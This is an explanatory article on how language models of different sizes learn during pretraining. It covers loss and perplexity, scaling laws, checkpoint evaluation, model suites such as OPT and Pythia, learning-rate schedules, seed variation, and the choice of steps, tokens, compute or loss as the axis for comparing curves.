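# Training trajectories of language models across scales: comparing how small and large models learn the same tasks

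## What a training trajectory is and how one is read

A training trajectory is the record of how a language model's loss and task scores change during training. Developers save copies of the model along the way, and researchers test each copy as they would a finished model and plot the results as a curve. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, contains a typical trajectory. It covers 54 saved copies, the earliest from 0.04 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training and the last from 4.19 trillion, all tested on the same questions under the same settings. Researchers can compare the curves of models of different sizes to see whether the large models learn what the small ones learn, and when.

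### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After the words "So long and thanks for", for example, a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller amounts to "your" and "that" (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

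Pretraining is the long first stage of training. At each position in a very large body of text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The text doesn't need to be labeled because it already contains the next token. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had no further training in following instructions or holding a conversation. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through pretraining, so it is also a base model, but with less training.

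The standard measure of progress is the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each actual next token in a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a checkpoint assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32 to the four tokens of a test text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.77 and 3.47, and their average, the loss, is 2.08. The perplexity is $e^{2.08}$, or 8. A model that narrowed every choice to eight equally likely tokens would have the same perplexity.

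If a later checkpoint doubles the probability of the last token, to 1/16, and leaves the other three unchanged, the loss falls to 1.91 and the perplexity to 6.7. Raising all four probabilities by about 19% would give the same result. Because the average can be the same for one large improvement as for many small ones, some studies of trajectories follow single tokens.

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model reaches if it gives every actual token a probability of 1. Perplexity also depends on the test text. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, a model tested on passages from its own training data may come close to 1 just by memorising them. Researchers therefore measure perplexity on a validation set kept out of training.

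Per-token averages can also mislead when two models split the same text into different tokens, because each average then runs over different units. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes measuring bits per byte of text instead, a unit that does not depend on the tokenisation. For example, a perplexity of 8 is 3 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per byte if the tokens average four bytes each.

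### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, usually given in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes $6N$ per token, and for a training run of $D$ tokens

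$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The estimate is rough because it leaves out the parameters that only turn tokens into vectors and the computation that grows with context length.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta that were each trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, and about $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ for the smallest, which has 125 million. At a checkpoint, $D$ is the number of tokens processed so far. Two OPT models at the same token count have seen the same amount of text, but the larger one may have used 1,400 times as much compute.

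A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters, tokens or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law. For models with ample data and enough time to converge,

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and tokeniser. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, about 0.95. The gains are dependable but small: by the same formula, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

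Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the loss along a single training run, as the sum of two terms:

$$L \approx a\,N^{-0.076} + b\,S^{-0.76}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of training steps (adjusted for the amount of text per step), and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula does not cover a brief initial phase. After that phase, the second term shrinks quickly, which produces the steep early part of the curve. The first term is the loss that a model of a given size approaches as training continues. This limit is lower for a larger model, and since the second term is the same for all sizes, the larger model also reaches any given loss in fewer steps.

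Loss changes fairly regularly over a training trajectory, but task performance is much less regular. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scaling law predicts how much better a model becomes at next-token prediction, but not which skills it acquires or in what order. Researchers have to test the checkpoints on tasks to find that out.

### Testing a checkpoint

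A base model can only continue text, so the tester writes the task as a text whose natural continuation is the answer. The prompt usually opens with a few solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting. Jurafsky and Martin print a 2-shot prompt built from MMLU, a collection of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The prompt gives two computer science questions with their answers, then a third question that ends at "Answer:". The examples mainly convey the task and the form of the answer, and they don't change the model's parameters.

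Most trajectory studies score multiple-choice questions without having the model write anything. For each option, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, given the prompt, and counts the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used testing library, recommend this scoring especially for small and weak models, because it can detect some grasp of a task in a model that could not write out a decent answer. The same reasoning applies to early checkpoints, which are weak in the same way.

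However, adding up log-probabilities favours short options. For example, a one-token option with probability 0.1 totals −2.30, while a three-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.4 totals −2.75, so the short option scores higher. Dividing each total by the number of tokens reverses the order, because the long option then scores −0.92 and the short one stays at −2.30. Xia and colleagues normalise by length this way. Other studies do not, so scores on the same task can differ between studies.

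The layout of the question also matters, sometimes more than the choice of model. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions that nearly all have four options. In one layout, the model saw only the question, and they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the other, the prompt also listed the options with letters, and they compared the probabilities of the letters. GPT-NeoX-20B's score fell from 38.0% with answer texts to 26.6% with letters, while Mistral-7B's rose from 50.1% to 72.4%.

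Those numbers have to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. With four options it is 25%, so GPT-NeoX-20B was barely above guessing in the lettered layout, although it plainly had some relevant knowledge. When a trajectory stays flat at chance, the model may likewise have knowledge that the question layout doesn't reveal. Guessing does not reliably produce scores below chance, so a model that stays well below it has a systematic preference for wrong options.

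For tasks without answer options, testers use exact match, which counts the model's answer as correct only if it equals the reference string, so an answer with one wrong letter scores zero. Liu and colleagues built 91 small tasks of this kind. In one, the model must turn "run" into "running"; in a harder version that chains two operations, the correct output is "RUNNING". Guesses are almost never right, so the chance level is close to zero.

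Test sets can also be too small to measure changes between checkpoints reliably. Several of the tests in *ZGCM-1* have 50 questions, so a single question moves the score by two points. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about seven points with 50 questions, compared with 1.3 points with the 1,425 questions the study uses for MMLU. On the small tests, only the overall trend is informative, and a dip between two neighbouring checkpoints is as likely to be noise as a real change.

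### Shapes of the curve

Most task scores rise more or less steadily with scale. A few other curve shapes have names, which apply whether the horizontal axis shows the size of finished models, their training compute, or one model's progress through training.

Emergence occurs when a score stays at chance over a range of scale and then rises. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, on which GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Within a single training run, the emergence time is the first checkpoint at which the score passes a stated threshold, such as 80% accuracy. Researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from the model and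 how much from the scoring method.

Inverse scaling means a score gets worse as models get larger or train longer, so the curve slopes downward and may fall below chance. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) presents tasks collected through a public contest. In one of them, the model has to repeat a sentence word for word, including a typing error such as "prios" for "priors". Small models mostly copy the error, while larger ones more often correct it and so fail the task.

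In U-shaped scaling, the score first falls and then recovers as scale increases. The curve often starts near chance, and it need not end higher than it started. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on the 11 prize-winning tasks from the contest and found U-shaped curves on six of them. In inverted-U scaling, the score rises and then falls as scale increases. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern in a task where the model must ignore an instruction inserted into its input.

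All these names refer to performance. Some tasks are scored by loss, for which lower is better, so a U-shaped trend appears as a hump on the graph. A reversal is any change in a trend's direction, whether across model sizes or over training time. An analyst who has only the left half of a U will see inverse scaling and may well predict that performance will keep falling.

### Why compare sizes

Comparisons of trajectories mainly try to answer whether models of different sizes pass through the same stages. If they do, researchers can study a small model, which costs less to train, in place of a large one, at least up to the point where the small one stops improving. A second question is how large a model must be, and how much training it needs, before it can solve a task, if it ever can. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows four OLMo 2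 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, through 26 checkpoints each on questions about which country has the larger area, and the smaller models do not reliably learn the task. The third question is whether researchers can predict a reversal from smaller models or earlier checkpoints, before they pay for the run in which it happens.

Until late 2022, there was little evidence on the training trajectories of large models. Xia and colleagues divide the earlier work into two groups. The first tested checkpoints of models with up to about 300 million parameters for particular kinds of knowledge, such as grammar or the handling of several languages. The second, which includes the work of Kaplan and colleagues, covered larger models but tracked only the loss.

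In December 2022 Xia and colleagues extended the comparison to 175 billion parameters. They obtained checkpoints of six OPT models from the developers and tested them on single tokens, longer passages and 74 multiple-choice tasks. Broadly, a checkpoint's perplexity predicted its behaviour better than its size did. Outsiders no longer need to ask for such checkpoints, because the developers of the Pythia and OLMo families have published dense series of them. Liu and colleagues used both families in their 2026 comparison of nine models.

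## Choosing models and checkpoints that can be compared

Comparing small and large models shows the effect of size only if the models differ in little else. Researchers therefore use model suites, which are families of models of several sizes, trained in nearly the same way, with checkpoints available. Suites vary a lot in what they keep the same across sizes.

The training algorithm adjusts the parameters once per step, after each batch of text. The batch size is the number of tokens in the batch, and the learning rate controls how large the adjustment is. Developers usually train smaller models with a higher learning rate, and often with a smaller batch.

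### The suites and what they hold constant

All six OPT models in the 2022 comparison share a tokeniser and the same training text. Only 180 billion of the 300 billion tokens are unique, so the models trained on some of the text more than once. But their batch sizes differ. Xia and colleagues list 0.5 million tokens per step for the 125M model, 4 million for the 13B and 30B models, and 2 million for the 175B model. The 125M model therefore took 600,000 steps to train on 300 billion tokens, and the 13B model took 75,000.

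Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is still the most controlled of the large public suites. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters, on the same text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens in every batch, so at step 50,000, for example, all eight models have trained on exactly the same text. They also trained each size a second time on a copy of the text with near-duplicates removed.

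Some differences remain even in Pythia. The learning rate peaks at 0.001 for the 70M model and at 0.00012 for the 12B model. The networks' proportions also vary, with 16 layers in the 1B model and 24 in both the next smaller and next larger models. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves the 1B model out of all its comparisons across sizes. The sizes in the model names can also be misleading because they include parameters that only convert tokens into vectors and back. Without those parameters, the 70M model has 19 million, and the largest model is 600 times the size of the smallest instead of 170 times. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding them from the count for most analyses.

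Pythia's models are weak by current standards because they were trained on only 300 billion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models on 4 trillion or more, but with less uniform settings. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the main training stage of the 7B model ended at 4 trillion tokens, while the 13B model had a higher peak learning rate and ran to 5 trillion. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists step 928,646 as the end of the 7B model's main stage, which implies a little over 4 million tokens per step. The 1B model's batches are about half that size.

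Liu and colleagues included Amber and Crystal, from the LLM360 project, to compare models of the same size trained on different text. Both have 7 billion parameters, but Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. Because their sizes match, comparing them can't show an effect of size.

Anthropic's unreleased research series has the widest range of sizes. McKenzie and colleagues, who received results from it for their contest, list eight sizes from 1.6 million to 51.5 billion parameters, each with 15 checkpoints. Outsiders can read the published curves but can't run new tests on the models.

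Newer public releases mostly offer better models rather than more controlled comparisons. When *Learning to Read Out* (2026) surveyed the public suites for a study of early training, Pythia was again the choice for comparing sizes, with OLMo 2 7B as a check on a different architecture. OLMo 3 has no main-stage checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. TinyLlama's first checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. These gaps matter less for studying abilities that appear late in training.

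Even a very open project can be unsuited to comparing model sizes. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents two models trained on about 12 trillion tokens each. One is an ordinary 8B network, while the other has 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion per token. Any difference between their training curves could therefore come from architecture rather than size.

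Two suites fill gaps that Pythia left. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained small Pythia models repeatedly to measure random variation. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters, each through its own complete schedule.

| Suite | Sizes | Held constant | Not held constant | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M–175B (six studied) | Text, tokeniser, 300B tokens | Batch size, steps, learning rate | 18–36 per size |
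| Pythia | 70M–12B (eight) | Text and its order, batch size, steps | Learning rate, network proportions | 154 per model, from step 0 |
| PolyPythias | 14M–410M (five) | As Pythia, within each size | Initial parameters, order of text | 154 per run, ten runs per size |
| OLMo 2 | 1B–32B | Main data mix | Batch size, learning rate, length of run | Start before step 1,000 (7B) |
| OLMo 3 | 7B in the studies here | One size only | – | None between steps 0 and 1,000 |
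| Amber, Crystal | 7B each | Size | Text | 360 for Amber |
| Anthropic series | 1.6M–51.5B (eight) | 400B tokens | Settings unpublished | 15 per size, unreleased |
| EvoLM | 0.5B, 1B, 4B | Source of text, complete schedule | Number of tokens, by design | One finished model per budget |

### How far apart the checkpoints are

If a model's score is below the threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, the model crossed the threshold somewhere in between, so its emergence time is known only as an interval.

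Evenly spaced checkpoints are the same number of tokens apart throughout training. With logarithmic spacing, each checkpoint comes at a fixed multiple of the one before, so the interval between checkpoints grows in proportion to the number of tokens seen. The Anthropic series is spaced logarithmically, with checkpoints that start at 0.03 billion tokens and roughly double until the last, at 400 billion. Fifteen evenly spaced checkpoints would have started at 27 billion tokens and missed everything earlier. However, logarithmic spacing dates late changes less precisely. In this series, an ability that appears at 140 billion tokens gets the same date as one that appears at 270 billion.

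Pythia combines logarithmic and linear checkpoint spacing. Its developers saved each model at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The linear spacing is coarse at first, because the step count doubles between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 100,000, it grows by only 1% from one checkpoint to the next.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) gives an idea of how much happens inside these gaps. The researchers calculated how far each training example moved a 70M Pythia model towards its final parameters, first exactly and then with an approximation that uses only the checkpoints at either end of a 1,000-step gap. The correlation between the approximate and exact values was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 around step 10,000 and 0.95 around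 step 100,000. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps is therefore more than enough late in training but too infrequent near the start.

Missing early checkpoints can also change a qualitative conclusion. *Learning to Read Out* examines the readout, the matrix that turns a model's internal state into a score for each token, and breaks it into components that grow or shrink over training. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the components peaked early and then decayed. When the analysis started at step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

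Checkpoints used to compare model sizes should also be at the same token counts, but OPT's rarely are. Based on the listed batch sizes, the 125M and 13B models both have checkpoints at only four token counts: 40, 120, 200 and 280 billion. At any other count, the analyst has to interpolate or compare models trained on different amounts of data.

Analysts often thin the checkpoints further to save computation. Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart. If two models learn a task at points closer together than the spacing, analysts can't tell which learned it first.

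### Why a checkpoint is not a finished model

The learning rate changes during training. It climbs from near zero during a short warm-up (1,430 steps in Pythia), reaches a peak, and then declines. A common choice for the decline is a cosine curve:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}\right)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens so far, $T$ the planned length of the run, and $\eta_{\max}$ and $\eta_{\min}$ the highest and lowest rates. If the rate ends at a tenth of its peak, it is still at 87% of the peak a quarter of the way through and at 55% halfway.

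While the learning rate is high, each batch changes the parameters a lot, and they keep overshooting good values. As the rate falls, the parameters settle and the loss drops. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had this drop, unlike a model whose learning rate had fully decayed by the same token count.

The token count or step number alone therefore doesn't identify a comparable model. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that generate text by a method other than next-token prediction, includes an extreme case. Two sets of runs had the same peak learning rate but different planned lengths. At step 2,000, one set was still warming up, at under 10% of the peak, while the other had completed its schedule.

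To measure this effect, Qi and colleagues trained one set of models to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens and took checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. On ordinary multiple-choice tests, the finished 40-billion-token model scored 49.38% and the 40-billion-token checkpoint scored 49.06%. They then briefly trained both on worked problems and tested them on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, with 16 attempts per question. The finished model solved 18.0% of the questions and the checkpoint solved 9.4%.

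Qi and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use checkpoints as stand-ins for finished smaller runs. This seems too strong for multiple-choice scores, where a gap of 0.3 points is smaller than many differences between model sizes. The warning is well founded for work that involves further training, though it is based on two token counts.

Comparisons across sizes are safest when the learning-rate schedules match. All Pythia models use a 143,000-step schedule, so at any given step they are at about the same fraction of their peak learning rates, and the handicap from incomplete decay is similar for each. Models from different suites can be at different points in their schedules after the same number of tokens. A Pythia model finishes training at about 300 billion tokens, but OLMo 2 7B's learning rate has barely begun to fall by then, because its schedule was planned for 5 trillion.

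Even the last checkpoint of OLMo 2's main training stage is unfinished, because the developers follow that stage with a second one on different text, which lowers the learning rate to zero. For the 1B model, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2025) gives a learning rate of about 0.000074 at the start of the second stage and a linear decline over 50 billion tokens.

### One long run or many finished ones

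Training a separate model for every point on the curve solves the schedule problem but takes more compute. If each budget is double the one before, as in EvoLM, all the runs together use just under twice the compute of the longest run, but they give only a handful of points. Replacing Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints with separate runs would take 72 times as much compute as the single run.

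A method that takes less compute is to continue training from an existing checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to zero. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a modified copy of OLMo 2 1B that was trained for 100,000 steps, with the learning rate falling to zero over the last 10,000. The original model had no version at step 100,000 whose learning rate had been lowered to zero, so the experimenters took its checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered the rate in the same way before comparing the two.

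Some developers now plan for this from the start by using a warmup–stable–decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, points out that any checkpoint from the constant stage can become a finished model after a short decay. That run spent 43.5 billion tokens on the constant stage and 6.5 billion on the decay. An analyst could finish a few important checkpoints at each model size, training each on another 10 to 20% as much text as it had already processed, and use undecayed checkpoints for the rest of the curve.

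### Random variation between runs

Two training runs with otherwise identical settings produce different models if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine the random initial parameters and the order of the text. OPT, OLMo and the larger Pythia models have only one run per size, so we can't tell from their curves how much of a difference between models is due to chance.

Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs with new seeds to the existing run at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M, for a total of 50 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new seed changes both the initial parameters and how documents are grouped into batches. At the 160M size, further runs change only one of the two.

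Average accuracy was quite stable across seeds. Most seeds of a given size followed similar curves, including the smaller models' decline late in training, and scores generally began to improve around step 1,000. Individual answers were much less stable, so two runs can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. It settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. If chance agreement on a four-option test is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

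Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, went wrong, with sudden spikes in the loss and sharp drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them because their final scores were more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten seeds. This test is crude, since a bad run inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, but the same two runs can also be identified by their loss spikes.

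The researchers also summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its parameters, such as the overall size of its weights, and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs departed from this order long before their scores fell, and later returned to an earlier state. The method was poor at forecasting, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably.

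How many seeds a claim about size needs depends on the gap. Suppose repeated runs of one size have scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are $n$ runs at each of two sizes. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, so a gap of $d$ amounts to two standard errors when

$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

A gap of three standard deviations needs only one run per size, if $\sigma$ is known from elsewhere. A gap of two needs two runs per size, a gap of one needs eight, and a gap of half a standard deviation needs 32.

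The formula covers ordinary scatter but not failed runs. At 410M, two runs in ten failed. If the true failure rate were 20%, the median of three runs would come from a failed run about 10% of the time, and the median of five about 6%. The true rate is very uncertain, because two failures in ten are compatible with anything from about 3% to 56%. A reasonable minimum is three seeds per size for a large gap, and eight to ten for a gap about as wide as the scatter.

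Hardly any comparison above a billion parameters includes several training runs at each size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one earlier set of ten 7B runs, but its checkpoints are not public. With only one run per size, the best evidence is a trend that holds across many sizes, since a single failed run would disturb it at only one point. Pythia also includes a second set of models trained on deduplicated text. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication, so this set can serve as a rough second run, although any difference between the two sets could come from the text.

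### How a faulty comparison shows in the curves

Batch size distorts comparisons most visibly when the horizontal axis shows steps. OPT's 13B model then appears to learn far sooner than the 125M model, partly because each of its steps contains eight times as much text. Plotting against tokens removes that shift, but the small model has still had eight times as many updates at any given token count. OPT's settings allow a partial check because the batch size halves between 30B and 175B. A difference that grows steadily up to 30B and then shrinks at 175B is more likely to come from batch size than from parameter count.

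Differences in loss caused by the learning rate tend to appear early and fade. *Learning to Read Out* includes an experiment with 31M-parameter models in which only the readout's learning rate varied. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with four times the normal rate had a loss 1.2 lower than the baseline. By the end of training, the losses of all the runs were within 0.06 of each other. When the loss curves of two model sizes start far apart and then converge, the analyst should check whether training settings explain the early gap before attributing it to size.

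An unfinished learning-rate schedule appears as a late bend in the training curve, where the loss falls quickly and scores often jump. If two models have schedules of different lengths, the bend comes at different token counts. In OLMo 2, the final learning-rate decline starts after 4 trillion tokens for the 7B model and after 5 trillion for the 13B model, so an ability that depends on it would seem to arrive later in the larger model. The bend may also have other causes. In the Agaram run, the loss dropped just as the developers lowered the learning rate, changed the training text and lengthened the passages, so the effects of these changes can't be separated using the curve alone.

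When early checkpoints are sparse, a curve can already be above chance at its first point, which then gives only an upper limit on the emergence time. The first checkpoint in the OPT comparison comes after 1 billion tokens for the 125M model but after 8 billion for the 13B, 30B and 175B models. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work that places the start of in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt, at about 2.5 billion tokens. The three largest OPT models have no checkpoint from before that point, so they can't be used to test whether model size changes when in-context learning starts.

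A failed run appears as one model size out of line with neighbouring sizes. The first thing to check is the training loss, because the two bad Pythia runs had a loss spike followed by a lasting drop in scores. If every Pythia size shows a sharp change at the same step, the cause may be the text, since all the models read the same batch at that step. PolyPythias can show whether it is for the smaller sizes, because a change caused by a particular batch should move or disappear when the data order changes.

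Finally, the checkpoint files can be wrong. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of 40 checkpoints from BLOOM, a multilingual suite, were byte-for-byte duplicates. On a graph, a duplicate looks like a stretch in which the model learned nothing. The analysts had to discard both checkpoints in each pair because they could not tell from the files which training step was the correct one.

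## Choosing what to line the curves up by: steps, tokens, compute or loss

To compare models of different sizes on one graph, analysts usually plot their scores against training steps, tokens, training compute or loss. The choice of axis doesn't change the scores, but it shifts the curves sideways relative to one another, so a model that leads on one axis can trail on another.

Changing the axis shifts the OPT curves a lot, because after 20,000 steps the 13B model has processed eight times as much text as the 125M model and used about 830 times as much compute. In Pythia, every model has the same batch size, so lining the curves up by steps or by tokens gives the same comparison, but larger models have still used more compute at the same step.

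### The same scores on four axes

Xia and colleagues plotted the same OPT scores on all four axes. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and averaged the accuracy over all the tasks. Each question came after two randomly chosen solved examples.

Larger models consistently scored higher at equal steps or equal tokens, but at equal compute smaller models scored higher, except for the 125M model. The curves of average accuracy against perplexity on held-out text largely overlapped for the six sizes, so a small and a large model with the same perplexity had about the same accuracy.

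All three results can be true because the axes suit different questions. Tokens are the right axis for comparing how much models learn from a given amount of text, and compute is the right axis for comparing how well they perform for a given amount of compute. When the curves are lined up by loss, any remaining gap between them is an effect of model size beyond its effect on loss.

All the OPT models trained on 300 billion tokens, so at any given amount of compute the larger model is much earlier in its run. The compute result is therefore not a reason to train small models. Xia and colleagues take it as a sign that the larger models had room to improve with more training.

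### A worked example

A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, makes the trade-off concrete. It gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text.

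Suppose the target is a loss of 2.3. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the second term is 0.354, which leaves 0.256 for the third, and the model needs about 280 billion tokens to reach that value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the second term is 0.183, so 45 billion tokens are enough. On a token axis, the larger model reaches the target after about a sixth as many tokens. On a compute axis, the smaller model reaches it slightly earlier, after $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations against $1.9 \times 10^{21}$. On a loss axis, both reach it at the same point by construction.

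The model that reaches a loss of 2.3 with the least compute lies between the two sizes, at about 2.1 billion parameters, 108 billion tokens and $1.35 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Well below that size, the compute needed rises steeply. A model with 300 million parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens, and one with fewer than 200 million would never reach that loss, because its second term alone is too large.

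These numbers are only illustrative, because other researchers later re-estimated the constants and the formula describes finished runs, in which the learning rate has fallen as planned. A 7B checkpoint saved at 45 billion tokens, midway through a much longer run, would have a somewhat higher loss than 2.3.

The formula accounts for the order that Xia and colleagues found at equal compute, subject to the same caution. The table compares four OPT models when each has used $10^{22}$ operations.

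| OPT model | Tokens processed | Share of its run | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B | 249 billion | 83% | 2.14 |
| 13B | 128 billion | 43% | 2.16 |
| 30B | 56 billion | 19% | 2.20 |
| 175B | 9.5 billion | 3% | 2.41 |

The 175B model is far behind because it has hardly started training. The 125M model is probably an exception because, according to the formula, more text was improving it little by the end of its run, when it had processed 2,400 tokens per parameter. Its final loss by the formula is 2.66, while the 1.3B model would reach 2.50 with the same compute, after only 29 billion tokens.

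### What a loss axis hides

Loss falls more and more slowly, so a loss axis squeezes the later part of training into a narrow strip. By the formula, a 1B model reaches a loss of 2.4 after 86 billion tokens, 2.3 after 280 billion and 2.2 after 1.6 trillion. The two drops of 0.1 have the same width on the graph, though the second takes seven times as many tokens. Getting from 2.20 to 2.18 increases the total number of tokens by another 63%. If one model acquires a skill at 2.20 and another at 2.18, their curves will appear to coincide, even though the difference may represent months of training.

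The loss ranges of models of very different sizes may also overlap little. By the formula, OPT's 175B model passes the final loss of the 125M model after about 3 billion tokens, but the 175B model's first available checkpoint comes after 8 billion. The real curves will differ from the formula, especially that early in a run. Even so, the evidence that the smallest and largest OPT models behave alike at equal loss probably comes mostly from comparing each size with the next one up, where the loss ranges overlap.

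A loss spike also complicates plotting scores against loss, because the curve doubles back and the model has two or three different scores at the same loss. On a token axis, the spike appears as a bump. If the points on the loss plot aren't joined in training order, analysts may mistake the loop for noise.

Finally, the loss values have to come from the same text and tokeniser, which is easy to arrange only within a suite.

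### A second test, with more text and separate tasks

The OPT result is an average over 74 tasks, which can hide size effects that go in opposite directions on different tasks, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. When they plotted each task separately, the scores still lined up with perplexity but fluctuated much more.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted every task separately. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese. They used 3 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest, roughly ten times as much text as OPT, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested six kinds of task in each language, some multiple-choice and others requiring a written answer.

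Du and colleagues plotted scores against training loss, and on each of the 12 datasets the points from the three models fell on one curve. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, for instance, two of the model sizes are indistinguishable at a loss of about 2.00. The table lists the Pearson correlations between score and loss, with all three models pooled. A value of −1 would mean that every point lies on one falling straight line.

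| Kind of task | English dataset | Correlation | Chinese dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | TriviaQA | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.982 |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.963 | C3 | −0.993 |
| Resolving pronouns | WinoGrande | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.972 |
| Examination questions | MMLU | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.884 |
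| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.829 |

The linear fit is weaker in the last two rows because scores on those tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and a straight line does not fit a curve that is flat and then rises. A single loss averaged over both languages worked about as well for the Chinese tasks as for the English ones.

These checkpoints were saved before their learning-rate schedules had finished, so Du and colleagues trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each model's schedule was planned for its own token count, and they plotted only its final checkpoint. The points again fell mostly on common curves. All these models scored near chance on the examination and mathematics tasks, so they could not be used to test the claim on those tasks.

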